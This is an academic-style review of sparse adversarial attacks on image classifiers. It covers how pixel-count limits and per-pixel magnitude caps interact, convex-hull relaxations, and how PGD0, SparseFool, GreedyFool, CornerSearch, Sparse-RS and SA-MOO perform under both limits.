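### What the NP-hardness claims cover

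The NP-hardness claims common in papers on sparse attacks are about different problems, and none compares the difficulty under both limits with the difficulty under only one.

Modas applies the term to finding the smallest number of changes that fools a classifier. He cites three works, on thresholding methods for sparse approximation, least squares with an l0 penalty, and convex optimisation with an l0 penalty. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to the same problem, with no cap on the size of each change, and cites a 1997 work by Davis and colleagues. Sparse approximation means reproducing a given signal as closely as possible from a few building blocks. The difficulty of this task makes the claim about neural networks plausible, but a result about least squares or convex functions doesn't automatically apply to the loss of a trained network.

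Zhong and Liu describe adversarial training in general, a different problem from finding an attack, as "at least NP-complete". Adversarial training means choosing the classifier's weights to minimise the loss under the worst permitted perturbation. They state the claim for any lp norm, so it also covers training against perturbations limited only in size and isn't specific to sparsity.

The general problem, with both limits, includes each single-limit problem as a special case. Setting ε = 1 removes the cap on the size of each change, and setting k to the total number of pixels removes the limit on how many can change. Any hardness result for either single-limit problem therefore also applies to the general problem. But this doesn't prove that adding a cap makes the count-limited problem harder.

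A small construction shows that the count limit can produce NP-hardness even in a linear classifier, provided the attack is targeted. The chosen label then has to beat every other label at once. Suppose there are six other labels, each slightly ahead, and one full change to a helpful entry is enough to overtake a label. Three entries are available:

| Entry | Labels that the chosen label overtakes |
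|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Q | 1, 3, 5 |
| R | 2, 4, 6 |

An attacker who starts with the most useful entry, P, still needs both Q and R, and so changes three entries when Q and R alone would have been enough. Finding the fewest entries that together deal with all the labels is the *set cover* problem, which is NP-hard. If only the size of each change is limited, the task becomes linear programming, which means finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Fast algorithms exist for linear programming, so the difficulty in this example comes entirely from the limit on the number of changed pixels.

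NP-hardness concerns how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with the size of the problem, so it does not establish how hard it is to attack a particular network. If an attack may change only two pixels, a CIFAR-10 image has 523,776 possible pairs, few enough to try them all. We also cannot infer from NP-hardness how many vulnerable images a practical attack will miss.

### Why PGD0's step size matters so much

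PGD0's step size determines both how far the entries move before each projection and how easily one entry can replace another in the support.

Suppose an image has one channel, the same cap ε for every entry, and values far from the ends of the image range. The projection then keeps the k largest proposed changes. PGD0 divides the gradient by its l1 norm, so a step of size η moves entry i by ηpᵢ, where pᵢ is the magnitude of entry i's gradient divided by the sum of all the magnitudes.

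Suppose entry i is in the support, has reached the cap, and its gradient still pushes it outward. Its proposed change has size ε + ηpᵢ. Entry j is outside the support, so it starts from zero and its proposed change has size ηpⱼ. Entry j displaces entry i only if

η(pⱼ − pᵢ) > ε.

In the three-pixel example from the previous section, the second step had η = 0.2, with normalised gradient magnitudes of 0.75 for the second pixel and 0.125 for the first. The left side is 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.125) = 0.125, which exceeds the cap of 0.1, so the second pixel replaced the first.

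An entry outside the support can't build up its change over several iterations, because every projection resets it to zero. It could have a larger gradient than the entries inside the support at every step and still never enter.

Both kinds of failure appear in a two-entry example with k = 1 and ε = 0.1. Raising entry A by δ increases the loss by 10δ − 40δ², and raising entry B by δ increases it by 9δ. At the original image, A's gradient is 10 and B's is 9, so PGD0 selects A. By the time A reaches the cap, its gradient has fallen to 2 and the total gain is 0.6, whereas choosing B would have given 0.9.

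With A at the cap, the gradients are 2 for A and 9 for B, so B replaces A only if η × 7/11 > 0.1, or η is above about 0.157. With B at the cap, the gradients are 10 for A and 9 for B, so A returns only if η × 1/19 > 0.1, or η is above 1.9.

| Step size η | What PGD0 does | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | stays with A | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | switches from A to B and stays there | 0.9 |
| 2 | keeps switching between A and B | alternates between 0.6 and 0.9 |

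An attack that takes small steps keeps changing the same set of pixels, while one that takes large steps keeps replacing the pixels in the set. With large steps, the attacker could save the best image found so far, but when a hundred pixels can be swapped at once, the attack may never find a good combination.

The right step size depends on how much the gradients differ, which varies between images and networks. If a step moves the average entry by a tenth of the cap, an unchanged entry can displace one at the cap only if its gradient is larger by more than ten times the average gradient magnitude. For an attack without a cap on CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues used a step in 2022 that moved the average entry by 0.5. With that step and a cap of 0.05 in a one-channel image, a difference of just over a tenth of the average would be enough, and the set of changed pixels would probably keep changing.

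When only the number of pixels is limited, the same condition applies, with the current size of entry i's change in place of ε. That change can grow as far as the image range allows, and a large change is harder to displace than one held at a small cap. So the cap doesn't cause the freezing. Multiplying the step size and the cap by the same factor leaves the condition unchanged, so an attacker who tightens the cap has to reduce the step size by the same factor.

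When only the size of each change is limited, the attack can change any number of pixels. Small steps add up over the iterations until a change reaches the cap, and the attack can still change a pixel that becomes useful late without restoring another to its original value.

Zhong and Liu report that when only the number of changed pixels is limited, the PGD0 attack is very likely to get trapped in local maxima, points that no small permitted step improves. Their own attack, Sparse-PGD, scores each pixel and changes those with the highest scores. It can also get stuck, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the same pixels selected. If the attack hasn't succeeded and the selection stays the same for three iterations in a row, they reset the scores at random.

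### Does combining the limits cause the difficulty?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to "coupling the ℓ0 regularizer and box constraints with a non-convex objective". The ℓ0 regularizer limits the number of changed pixels, the box constraints cap the size of each change and keep pixel values within the image range, and the objective is a nonlinear loss.

Combining the two limits is not enough to make the search hard. If the loss is linear and the attack is untargeted, sorting solves the problem under both limits. In each iteration, Zhu and colleagues' algorithm replaces the loss with a simple quadratic approximation and finds the exact best perturbation for that approximation under both limits, deciding separately whether to change each entry.

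Much of the difficulty remains when only the number of changed pixels is limited. Croce and Hein attacked 89 images from Restricted ImageNet with a budget of 100 pixels and no limit on the size of each change. CornerSearch succeeded on 64.0% of them, SparseFool on 49.4% and PGD0 on 39.3%, so PGD0 missed at least 22 vulnerable images. Cinà and colleagues tested eight more recent attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, with up to 1,000 iterations each. With at most 24 changed entries, success rates ranged from 13% for the basic version of the Brendel and Bethge attack to 77% for σ-zero, so the weaker attacks failed on many images for which a successful perturbation existed.

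Without the limit on the number of changed pixels, the allowed perturbations form a single box, and the attacker doesn't have to choose which pixels to change. The nonlinear loss can still have local maxima inside that box, but the attacker can no longer get stuck with a poor set of pixels.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the nonlinear loss and the count of changed entries make the search difficult. With a cap of 0.05 on ImageNet, their full attack changed 2,889 entries on average. When they removed the step that limits how fast the count can grow and the step that helps the attack escape poor local minima, the average rose to 16,343 under the same cap. They attribute the increase to the nonlinear loss and to the count's sensitivity to the penalty weight λ. They didn't run the same comparison without a cap, so the experiment doesn't show how much the cap contributes.

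Zhong and Liu's results provide a more direct check on the cap. They attacked a standard ResNet-34 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, by changing pixels in a fixed circular pattern of 208 pixels. The attack chose where to put the circle and how much to change each pixel. Their ensemble, sparse-AutoAttack, combines the random search Sparse-RS with two versions of Sparse-PGD, and an image counts as fooled if any of the three succeeds. Comparing a single attack with the ensemble gives the minimum number of vulnerable images that attack missed. The shares below are calculated from the classifier's robust accuracies and its clean accuracy of 83.0%.

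| Magnitude cap | Test images that the ensemble fooled | Share of these that Sparse-RS missed | Share that the stronger Sparse-PGD version missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64/255 | 74.2% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 32/255 | 67.4% | 25% | 1% |
| 16/255 | 59.0% | 35% | 2% |
| 8/255 | 38.8% | 38% | 8% |

As the cap tightened, the ensemble fooled fewer images, and each attack also missed a larger share of the images known to be vulnerable. The circle's size was fixed, so the number of possible supports stayed the same and can't explain the extra misses. The most likely cause is that fewer of the permitted perturbations still worked.

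These results support part of Zhu and colleagues' claim. Even without a cap on the size of each change, the pixel budget and the nonlinear loss make the search unreliable, and a tighter cap makes it miss more attacks. An attacker free to choose individual pixels would also need to change more of them as the cap tightened, and so would have more possible sets of pixels to search. This experiment couldn't measure that effect.

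## Does the problem become easier if total change is limited instead of the pixel count?

Under a pixel budget, an attacker can't move gradually from one set of pixels to another, because the images in between have too many changed pixels. Limiting the total change (the l1 norm) instead of the count permits those images. If the cap on the size of each change stays in place, the permitted perturbations form a single convex set. This makes the search easier, but many perturbations in that set change far more pixels than the pixel budget allows.

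### The smallest convex set

Count entries rather than pixels for now, and ignore the image range. The *convex hull* of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. For all perturbations with at most k changed entries, each changed by at most ε, the convex hull is the set of every δ with

‖δ‖₁ ≤ kε and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

*Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (Bertsimas, King and Mazumder, 2015) states this result for the problem of choosing the k most useful variables in a linear regression. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) proves a version for images that includes the allowed range of pixel values.

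Half of the proof is short. At most k changes, each of size at most ε, add up to at most kε, so every perturbation within the joint budget satisfies both inequalities. The inequalities define a convex set, so that set also contains every weighted average of those perturbations.

The other half shows that the set contains nothing else. Every point in it is a weighted average of its corners, the points that don't lie midway between two other points of the set. Suppose one entry of a perturbation has a size strictly between 0 and ε.

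- If the total change is below kε, the attacker can raise or lower that entry slightly. The original perturbation lies midway between the two results, so it isn't a corner.
- If the total is exactly kε, a second entry must also lie strictly between 0 and ε, because whole multiples of ε plus a single fraction can't add up to kε. Moving a tiny amount from one entry to the other, or back the other way, gives two permitted perturbations with the original midway between them.

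Each entry of a corner is therefore −ε, 0 or ε, and at most k entries can be non-zero because of the limit on the total. So every corner is within the joint budget, which completes the proof.

For example, with k = 2 and ε = 0.1, the perturbation (0.1, 0.05, 0.05) changes three entries and has a total of 0.2. It is the average of (0.1, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0.1), which change two entries each. On a real image, the number of changed entries can exceed k by much more. With k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the total may reach 10, which is enough to change 2,550 of the 3,072 entries in a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 each.

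The image range makes the exact hull smaller. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen measure each change as a fraction of the largest change allowed in that direction, and the fractions may add up to at most k. Suppose five entries have the value 0.98, with k = 1 and ε = 0.1. Raising all five to 1 is a total change of 0.1, which is within the simple l1 limit. But each entry has changed by the most the image range allows, so the fractions add up to 5 and the perturbation is outside the hull. If k counts RGB pixels, each pixel contributes only the largest fraction among its three channels, so changing the other two channels by the same fraction does not increase the sum.

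### What happens to the best attack

A linear objective has the same maximum over the joint budget as over its convex hull. Each point in the hull is a weighted average of points in the budget, and the objective's value there is the same weighted average of its values at those points, so it can't exceed the largest of them. In the eight-entry linear example from the previous section, with k = 3 and ε = 0.1, the best gain is 2.4 on both sets.

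The cap is still needed for this result. If only the total were limited, an attacker would put the whole 0.3 on the strongest entry and gain 3.0. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen found that in images with many entries, the cap removes almost none of the set's volume. But it does remove the sharp corners, where a linear function reaches its maximum.

For a nonlinear loss, the best point in the hull may change more than k entries. Bertsimas and colleagues note that in most regression instances, the best fit under the convex limits is better than the best fit with k variables. *Efficient Quadratic Corrections for Frank-Wolfe Algorithms* (2025) reports tests on a regression problem with 500 variables, where the solver built its solution as a weighted average of corners and needed more corners at k = 3 than at k = 30.

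The two-entry example that trapped PGD0, the gradient attack with a pixel budget, shows both effects. It has k = 1 and ε = 0.1, and the gains are 10δ − 40δ² for entry A and 9δ for entry B. An attacker with A at the cap gains 0.6 and can't reach B's 0.9 without switching entries in a single jump. If only the total has to stay within 0.1, the attacker can move the change from A to B a little at a time, and the gain rises steadily to about 0.906. The resulting perturbation is better but breaks the one-entry limit, because it changes A by 0.0125 and B by 0.0875. Here, dropping A and raising B to the cap gives the best one-entry attack. With many entries and a nonlinear loss, keeping the k largest changes doesn't always give the best combination.

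The network's loss can still have local maxima inside the convex set.

### Projecting onto the convex set

Shirian and colleagues use this kind of set, with a budget B for the total change and a cap c on each entry. Their projection finds the nearest perturbation that satisfies both limits and the image range. Let vᵢ be the proposed change to entry i, and let lᵢ and uᵢ be the ends of its permitted interval. Then

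zᵢ = clip(sign(vᵢ) × max(|vᵢ| − θ, 0), lᵢ, uᵢ),

which shrinks every proposed change by the same threshold θ, sets changes smaller than θ to zero, and clips the rest. If clipping alone (θ = 0) keeps the total within B, the projection is finished. Otherwise, the program has to find the θ that makes the total equal B. The total never rises as θ grows, so the program can use bisection: it tests the middle of the range that must contain θ, keeps the half that still contains it, and repeats this 32 times.

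Suppose the proposed changes are 0.30, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.02, with B = 0.2 and c = 0.1, and the image range leaves enough room. Clipping alone gives a total of 0.30, which exceeds B. Subtracting the correct threshold, 0.05, before clipping gives 0.10, 0.07, 0.03 and 0. The projection for a budget of two entries would instead give 0.10, 0.10, 0 and 0.

This projection lets new entries into the perturbation gradually. In the two-entry example, PGD0 with a step size of 0.1 never switched away from A. With the same step size and the new projection, the first move changes the perturbation from (0.1, 0) to about (0.068, 0.032), and the gain rises from 0.6 to 0.78.

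Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, had already worked out the exact projection for a limit on total change combined with the valid range of pixel values. Earlier attacks enforced the two limits one after the other. Croce and Hein proved that this never leaves more total change than the exact projection and often leaves less, so the attack can't reach some of the permitted images. Using the exact projection improved nearly every attack they tested.

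### Lowering the cap while the total stays fixed

Shirian and colleagues tested how much l1 attacks depend on large changes to a few entries by adding their cap and projection to three existing attacks. They left the attacks' objectives and update rules unchanged.

- APGD-L1, from *Mind the Box*, adjusts its step size and the number of entries it updates as it runs.
- SLIDE, which Tramèr and Boneh published in 2019, lowers the margin by updating only the 1% of entries with the largest gradients.
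- FMN-L1, which Pintor and colleagues published in 2021, looks for the smallest total change that fools the classifier.

Each attack ran for 100 steps from a single start. Shirian and colleagues attacked two standard networks for each dataset: ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 for ImageNet. They used all 10,000 test images from each CIFAR dataset and 1,000 ImageNet images, and attacked only those that the network classified correctly. The budgets B were 2 and 4 for CIFAR and 10 and 20 for ImageNet. The caps were 64/255, 32/255, 16/255, 8/255, 4/255 and 2/255, along with a cap of 1, which is equivalent to no cap.

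The cap selected for each combination of network and attack was the tightest one that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. At the larger budgets, this cap was at most 32/255 in all 18 combinations, with a median of 8/255. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success. The selection rule guaranteed at least 95%, so the low caps are more informative than this figure. Requiring 99% instead of 95% raised the median cap to 32/255.

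The results for APGD-L1 at the larger budgets were:

| Dataset and network | Selected cap | Success without a cap | Success with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 96.9% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 97.5% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 2/255 | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% |
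| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% |

SLIDE's results are harder to interpret because its uncapped runs used its original projection, which Croce and Hein had found to be approximate, while its capped runs used the exact one. Part of the success it kept under the cap may therefore come from the better projection.

The attacks stayed successful by spreading the change over more entries. Shirian and colleagues measured this with the *effective support*, ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂², where ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of the squared changes. It equals the number of changed entries when they all change by the same amount, and is lower when some changes are much larger than others. Across the 18 combinations, effective support rose by a median of 177%, and the largest change fell by a median of 80%. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*,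 also prefer measures like effective support to a plain count, because a count treats a tiny change like a large one.

The capped attacks could have looked more spread out only because they used less of the budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues took each successful capped perturbation and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with the same total change. For APGD-L1 on ImageNet with ResNet-50, the median effective support was 1,770 with the cap and 215 without it, and the median largest change was 0.016 with the cap and 0.457 without it.

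The capped ImageNet images were also closer to the originals on LPIPS and DISTS, two learned measures of visual similarity. With APGD-L1 on ResNet-50, the median distance fell by 68% on LPIPS and 62% on DISTS. The reductions were smaller for FMN-L1 (38% and 33%) and SLIDE (26% and 18%).

### Clipping a finished perturbation

A simpler way to meet the cap is to run the attack without it and then clip every change that is too large. Shirian and colleagues compared this with enforcing the cap at every step. They tested both methods on ResNet-18 with 4,750 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, B = 4 and a cap of 16/255.

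| Attack | Success when clipped afterwards | Improvement from enforcing the cap at every step |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 | 46.7% | 45 percentage points |
| FMN-L1 | 3.8% | 88 percentage points |

Both attacks reached about 92% when they enforced the cap throughout. Clipping afterwards removes part of the change without redistributing it. In the eight-entry linear example, an uncapped attack with a total change of 0.3 puts it all on the strongest entry. Clipping that change to 0.1 cuts the gain from 3.0 to 1.0, while an attack that enforces the cap throughout changes three entries and gains 2.4.

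Clipping probably weakens FMN-L1 more because FMN-L1 searches for the smallest perturbation that works. Its result lies close to the decision boundary, so removing even a little of the change can restore the correct label. APGD-L1 keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so some of its perturbations still work after clipping.

### When a tighter cap raises the success rate

On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of the images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Adding a cap can raise the success rate only if the search is imperfect, so the uncapped attack must have missed successful changes that exist for at least 122 of the 800 images.

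At the selected cap of 4/255, APGD-L1's success was 106% of its uncapped success, but only 85% of its success at 32/255. Measured against the 32/255 result, the 4/255 cap would not have met the 95% requirement. This weakens the claim that the attack needs no large changes on this network.

Shirian and colleagues tested whether more searching would remove such anomalies. They ran APGD-L1 five times on 700 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 and B = 20, both without a cap and with a cap of 64/255, and kept the highest-loss result for each image.

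| Search | Success without a cap | Success at 64/255 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1, one run | 88.7% | 92.7% | 4.0 points |
| APGD-L1, best of two runs | 91.1% | 93.7% | 2.6 points |
| APGD-L1, best of five runs | 92.4% | 94.4% | 2.0 points |
| FMN-L1, 500 steps | 90.3% | 95.0% | 4.7 points |

Restarting APGD-L1 only halved the difference. After five runs, the attack succeeded on 18 images only with the cap and on four only without it. Shirian and colleagues didn't repeat the test on ViT-B/16, where the anomaly was largest.

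One possible explanation is that a looser cap makes choosing pixels harder again. With a fixed total and no cap, the corners of the permitted set are changes to only a few entries, so the attack has to find the right few. With a tight cap, it can spread the change over many useful entries, and a poor choice among them weakens the attack less.

The uncapped results are more reliable for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On 1,000 images, APGD-L1 and FMN-L1 came within 2.8 percentage points of the 98.5% success rate of l1-AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks. Running APGD-L1 from five starts raised its success rate with and without the cap, and the capped attack still kept 95.8% of the uncapped success.

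### Adversarially trained models

Networks trained on attacked images gave less consistent results. Shirian and colleagues tested four of them with APGD-L1 and SLIDE, using B = 4 on CIFAR-10 and B = 20 on ImageNet.

| Network and the attacks used in training | Tightest cap for APGD-L1 | Tightest cap for SLIDE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18, l1 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18, three norms (l1, l2 and l-infinity) | 64/255 | 64/255 |
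| CIFAR-10, XCiT-S12, l-infinity | none | 64/255 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12, l-infinity | none | 4/255 |

"None" means that no tested cap kept 95% of the uncapped success. Both cases are transformers trained against l-infinity attacks, which make small changes to any number of entries. These networks have learned to resist the spread-out perturbations that a cap forces the attacker to use, so attacks on them probably depend more on large changes to a few entries.

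SLIDE's result with a cap of 4/255 on ImageNet is weak evidence against this. Even without a cap, SLIDE fooled the network on 6.0% of the images, while APGD-L1 fooled it on 20.8% of the same images. SLIDE therefore missed at least 71% of the images known to be vulnerable. The success rates on the two PreActResNet-18 networks were also low, between 7.8% and 12.8% without a cap.

### A fixed total is not a fixed pixel budget

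By the convex-hull result, and leaving the image range aside, a total budget B with a cap c corresponds to a count of

k = B/c.

This conversion is an inference from the hull; Shirian and colleagues don't make it. Under it, the corresponding k doubled each time they halved the cap. On ImageNet with B = 20, k is 20 without a cap, 1,275 at 4/255 and 2,550 at 2/255.

Their measurements for APGD-L1 on ResNet-50 agree with this arithmetic. If each change is at most 4/255, a perturbation that uses the full total of 20 has to change at least 20 ÷ (4/255) = 1,275 entries. The median effective support was 1,770, and the number of changed entries can't be lower than the effective support. So at least half of the successful perturbations in that comparison changed 1,770 entries or more, which would exceed a limit of 1,275.

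Lowering the cap on each change reduces an attacker's gain less when the number of changes can grow. In the eight-entry linear example, three changes of 0.2 give a gain of 4.8. If the cap falls to 0.1 and the total stays at 0.6, the attacker can change six entries and gain 3.6. If the count stays at three, the gain is 2.4.

The study therefore shows that attackers can often replace large changes to a few entries with small changes to many, but it doesn't test whether they could succeed with small changes to the same few entries. The uncapped ImageNet attack had a median effective support of 215 entries. If an attack could change only that many, a cap of 4/255 would limit the total change to about 3.4 instead of 20. Testing that case requires limiting the number of changed pixels directly, and either holding k fixed as the cap falls or comparing attacks at equal kε.

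## How do attacks that pick pixels greedily or by sampling work under both limits?

An attack with a limit on the number of changed pixels needs a way to choose them. PGD0 chooses them again at every step, through its projection. Other attacks score the pixels and change those with the best scores, or try many combinations and keep whatever works. Adding a magnitude cap to these other attacks takes little more than an extra clipping step, but the search takes longer because each change has less effect and the attack has to find more changes that work together.

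### SparseFool: a flat boundary, one entry at a time

Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, in *SparseFool*, justify their flat approximation of the decision boundary by observing that the boundary curves very little near an ordinary image. They look for the smallest total change that reaches the plane, which usually involves few entries. One round works as follows:

1. DeepFool, an older attack that looks for a short route across the boundary, supplies a point x_B just on the other side.
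2. At x_B, the attack subtracts the gradient of the original label's score from the gradient of the wrong label's score. The result, w, is perpendicular to the plane, and a large |wᵢ| means that changing entry i brings the image towards the plane quickly.
3. The attack takes the unused entry d with the largest |w_d| and changes it by |wᵀ(x − x_B)| / |w_d|, which is enough to reach the plane with that entry alone.
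4. It clips the entry to its permitted interval. If the image is still short of the plane, it returns to step 3 with the next entry.
5. Once the image reaches the plane, the attack checks the label. If the label hasn't changed, a new round starts from the current image.

Step 4 applies the cap by narrowing the interval around each original value. In the linear example with eight entries, the label changes once the loss rises by 3.9. Under a cap of 0.2, the strongest entry would have to move by 0.39 to change the label alone, so it stops at 0.2 and the loss must still rise by 1.9. The next entry would have to move by about 0.24 and also stops at 0.2. The third has to move by only 0.05 to change the label. Under a cap of 0.1, the attack has to change all eight entries.

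The order in step 3 gives the smallest total change, but not always the fewest changed entries, because it doesn't account for how far each entry can move. Suppose the cap is 0.1 and the attack needs a gain of 0.7. The strongest entry has a weight of 10, but its value is 0.98, so it can rise by only 0.02. SparseFool changes this entry first, which gains 0.2, and then moves an entry with weight 8 by 0.0625 to gain the remaining 0.5. Moving the second entry alone by 0.0875 would have been enough.

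Modas and colleagues found that the attack converges better if it aims at a plane beyond the boundary, up to several times as far away. On CIFAR-10 they used a factor of three. Aiming farther takes fewer rounds but changes more entries, and a cap on the size of each change makes this trade-off worse. In the eight-entry example, aiming 1.5 times as far raises the required gain to 5.85. Changing one entry is still enough if entries can move by 1, but under a cap of 0.2 the attack changes five entries instead of three.

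SparseFool is fast because it doesn't search over combinations of pixels. On a VGG-19 network for CIFAR-10, with no cap on the size of each change, Modas and colleagues measured 0.34 seconds per image, compared with 103 seconds for the one-pixel attack, an evolutionary search that uses only the model's outputs. But SparseFool changed a median of 1.07% of the pixels, about seven times as many as the one-pixel attack. They attribute this gap to SparseFool minimizing the total change, with the decision boundary approximated as a plane, instead of the number of changed pixels.

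Two of their ImageNet pictures also qualify the finding that the number of pixels SparseFool changes stops falling once the cap reaches about 25/255. In one picture, the attack changed 3.2% of the pixels at a cap of 10/255, 0.84% at 30/255 and 0.17% without a cap. In the other, it also changed less than a quarter as many pixels without a cap as at 30/255. The finding is based on a plot of medians whose axis extends to 12,000 pixels, so a drop of a few hundred is hard to see.

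### GreedyFool: add pixels, then remove the spare ones

SparseFool changes each entry at most once per round, as if the entries' effects simply added up. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, drop that assumption by recomputing the gradient after every addition and adjusting all the selected pixels each time. In the adding stage, the attack repeats three operations until the label changes:

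1. It computes the gradient of the margin at the latest altered image.
2. It multiplies each unselected pixel's gradient by a visibility weight between 0 and 1, and selects the pixels with the largest results.
3. It moves all the selected pixels in the direction that lowers the margin, with a step size of half the cap, and clips every entry that exceeds the cap.

At caps of 128/255 or more, each round selects one new pixel. At tighter caps, the attack selects one pixel in the first round, two in the second, three in the third and so on. It can therefore reach 561 pixels with 33 gradient computations, but the last round adds 33 pixels at once, some of which may be unnecessary.

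The removal stage tries to eliminate such surplus pixels. The attack restores the pixel with the smallest change to its original value, then rescales the remaining changes to try to compensate. It tests every strength from 1/255 up to the cap and keeps the weakest version that still fools the classifier. If none does, the attack reapplies the pixel's change and marks the pixel as necessary. Under a cap of 10/255, each removal takes ten classifier evaluations, which can run as one batch. For 537 selected pixels, the stage needs at most 5,370 evaluations.

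A tight cap probably makes removal less effective, since changes that have reached the cap can't grow to make up for a removed one. Dong and colleagues tested the removal stage only with a cap of 10/255, so their results can't confirm this.

The visibility weights come from two networks that Dong and colleagues trained against each other. A generator gives every pixel a distortion score between 0 and 1. Random noise of up to 8/255 is then added to the image, with less noise where the score is high, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish the noisy image from a clean one. The generator could fool the discriminator by giving every pixel a score of 1, so the training objective includes a small penalty for high scores. The attack excludes the 30% of pixels with the highest scores, gives full weight to the 25% with the lowest, and scales the weight linearly in between. These weights affect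 only which pixels the attack selects. The cap on the size of each change is the same for all pixels, whereas Croce and Hein's σ-map gives every entry its own limit.

Dong and colleagues measured what each part contributes on ImageNet, using an Inception-v3 network and a cap of 10/255. To measure visibility, they trained a detector to separate attacked images from clean ones, so 50% accuracy is no better than chance.

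| Version | Mean changed pixels | Median | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding only | 537 | 188 | 75.7% |
| Adding and removal | 427 | 161 | 75.4% |
| Adding with the visibility map | 607 | 243.5 | 68.5% |
| All three | 552 | 222.5 | 67.9% |

Removal cut the mean number of changed pixels by 21% without the map and by 9% with it. The map made the attack harder to detect but raised the mean number of changed pixels from 427 to 552. A detector's accuracy is weak evidence of what people would notice, and Dong and colleagues didn't test human viewers.

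Each halving of the cap on pixel changes more than doubled the median number of changed pixels, as the linear model predicts. The median was 222.5 pixels at 10/255, 472 at 5/255 and 1,121 at 2.5/255, where the detector did no better than chance.

Another of their tests suggests that the linear model has limits even for such small changes. In a linear model, the best attack moves every selected entry by the full cap, so only the sign of each gradient matters. When Dong and colleagues kept only the signs in the adding stage at 10/255, the mean count rose from 537 to 1,149, most likely because the network's loss curves enough within 10/255 for the relative sizes of the changes to matter.

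### CornerSearch: rank single changes, then sample combinations

Croce and Hein's CornerSearch needs only the classifier's scores. It first tests eight versions of each pixel, changing one pixel at a time. Without a cap on the size of each change, the eight versions are the corners of the RGB colour cube, such as black, white and pure red. With a cap, they are the eight combinations of adding or subtracting ε in each channel, clipped to the image range. Under the σ-map, each pixel has only two versions, one lighter and one darker.

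If a single change flips the label, the attack stops. Otherwise, it ranks the changes once for each wrong label, by how much they raise that label's score relative to the original label's. It also makes one ranking for the best wrong label overall. With ten classes, this gives ten rankings.

The attack then combines changes, starting with two pixels and increasing the number until it succeeds or reaches the budget. For each ranking and each number of pixels k, it draws k changes from the top N, choosing rank i with probability

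P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N².

With N = 100, each draw picks the top change with probability 1.99% and the last one with probability 0.01%. The top half of the list accounts for 75% of the draws. Drawing two ranks at random and keeping the better one gives the same distribution.

Croce and Hein considered a greedy alternative, which would keep the best change and then test all the pixels again. They rejected it because the repeated tests would take too much computation and a poor early choice would make the later choices worse. Sampled combinations don't depend on one another, so the classifier can also process them in large batches.

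On a CIFAR-10 image, testing the single pixels takes 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 queries. Croce and Hein drew 1,000 combinations per ranking, so each value of k adds at most 10,000 queries. An attack that succeeds with two pixels therefore uses at most 18,192 queries, and one that needs 20 pixels uses at most 198,192. A magnitude cap doesn't change the number of queries in the first phase, but it increases the number in the second.

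On a 224 by 224 image, the first phase alone takes 401,408 queries. Croce and colleagues note that this is more than 40 times the 10,000 queries they allowed other black-box attacks on ImageNet, and they gave CornerSearch 600,000.

The length of the list also matters more under a cap. The attack can only use the top N changes, and as Croce and Hein describe the method, several of these can be versions of the same pixel. A list of 100 changes is long enough for an attack that needs two pixels but too short for one that needs 200.

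### Sparse-RS and SA-MOO: judge whole sets of pixels

Sparse-RS, which also uses only the scores, skips the single-pixel tests. It starts with k random pixels, each set to a random corner of the colour cube. Each iteration replaces some of them with new random pixels and colours, queries the classifier once, and keeps the new set only if the loss improves. The share it replaces shrinks over time, so early iterations explore widely and later ones refine the result.

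Croce and colleagues state that in the standard pixel setting of Sparse-RS, only the image range limits the size of each change, and the attack uses that full range by design. Replacing the colour corners with the corners of the ±ε cube would cap the size of each change without altering the search.

Their analysis of a linear classifier with inputs of 0 or 1 gives an idea of what this would cost. Suppose the attack replaces one input at a time and needs k inputs that all belong to the m most useful of d. The expected number of queries is then below

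(d − k) × k × (ln k + 2) / (m − k).

With d = 1,024 and m = 200, the bound is about 230 queries for k = 10 and about 6,100 for k = 100. If a tighter cap means an attacker must change ten times as many inputs, the bound in this example grows about 27-fold.

SA-MOO, an evolutionary attack from 2023, tries to reduce the size of the perturbation as well. Williams and Li, in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, maintain a population of two candidate perturbations. Each consists of up to k pixels, and each channel of those pixels has a change of −1, 0 or 1, with zero drawn 30% of the time. In every generation, the attack does the following:

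1. It exchanges some pixels between the two candidates (crossover).
2. It replaces some pixels in each candidate with new random ones (mutation).
3. It queries the classifier and keeps the two best of the old and new candidates.

The attack ranks any candidate that fools the classifier above any that doesn't. It ranks successful candidates by Euclidean (l2) norm and unsuccessful ones by loss, with lower values better in both cases. The attack therefore looks for a wrong label first and reduces the perturbation afterwards.

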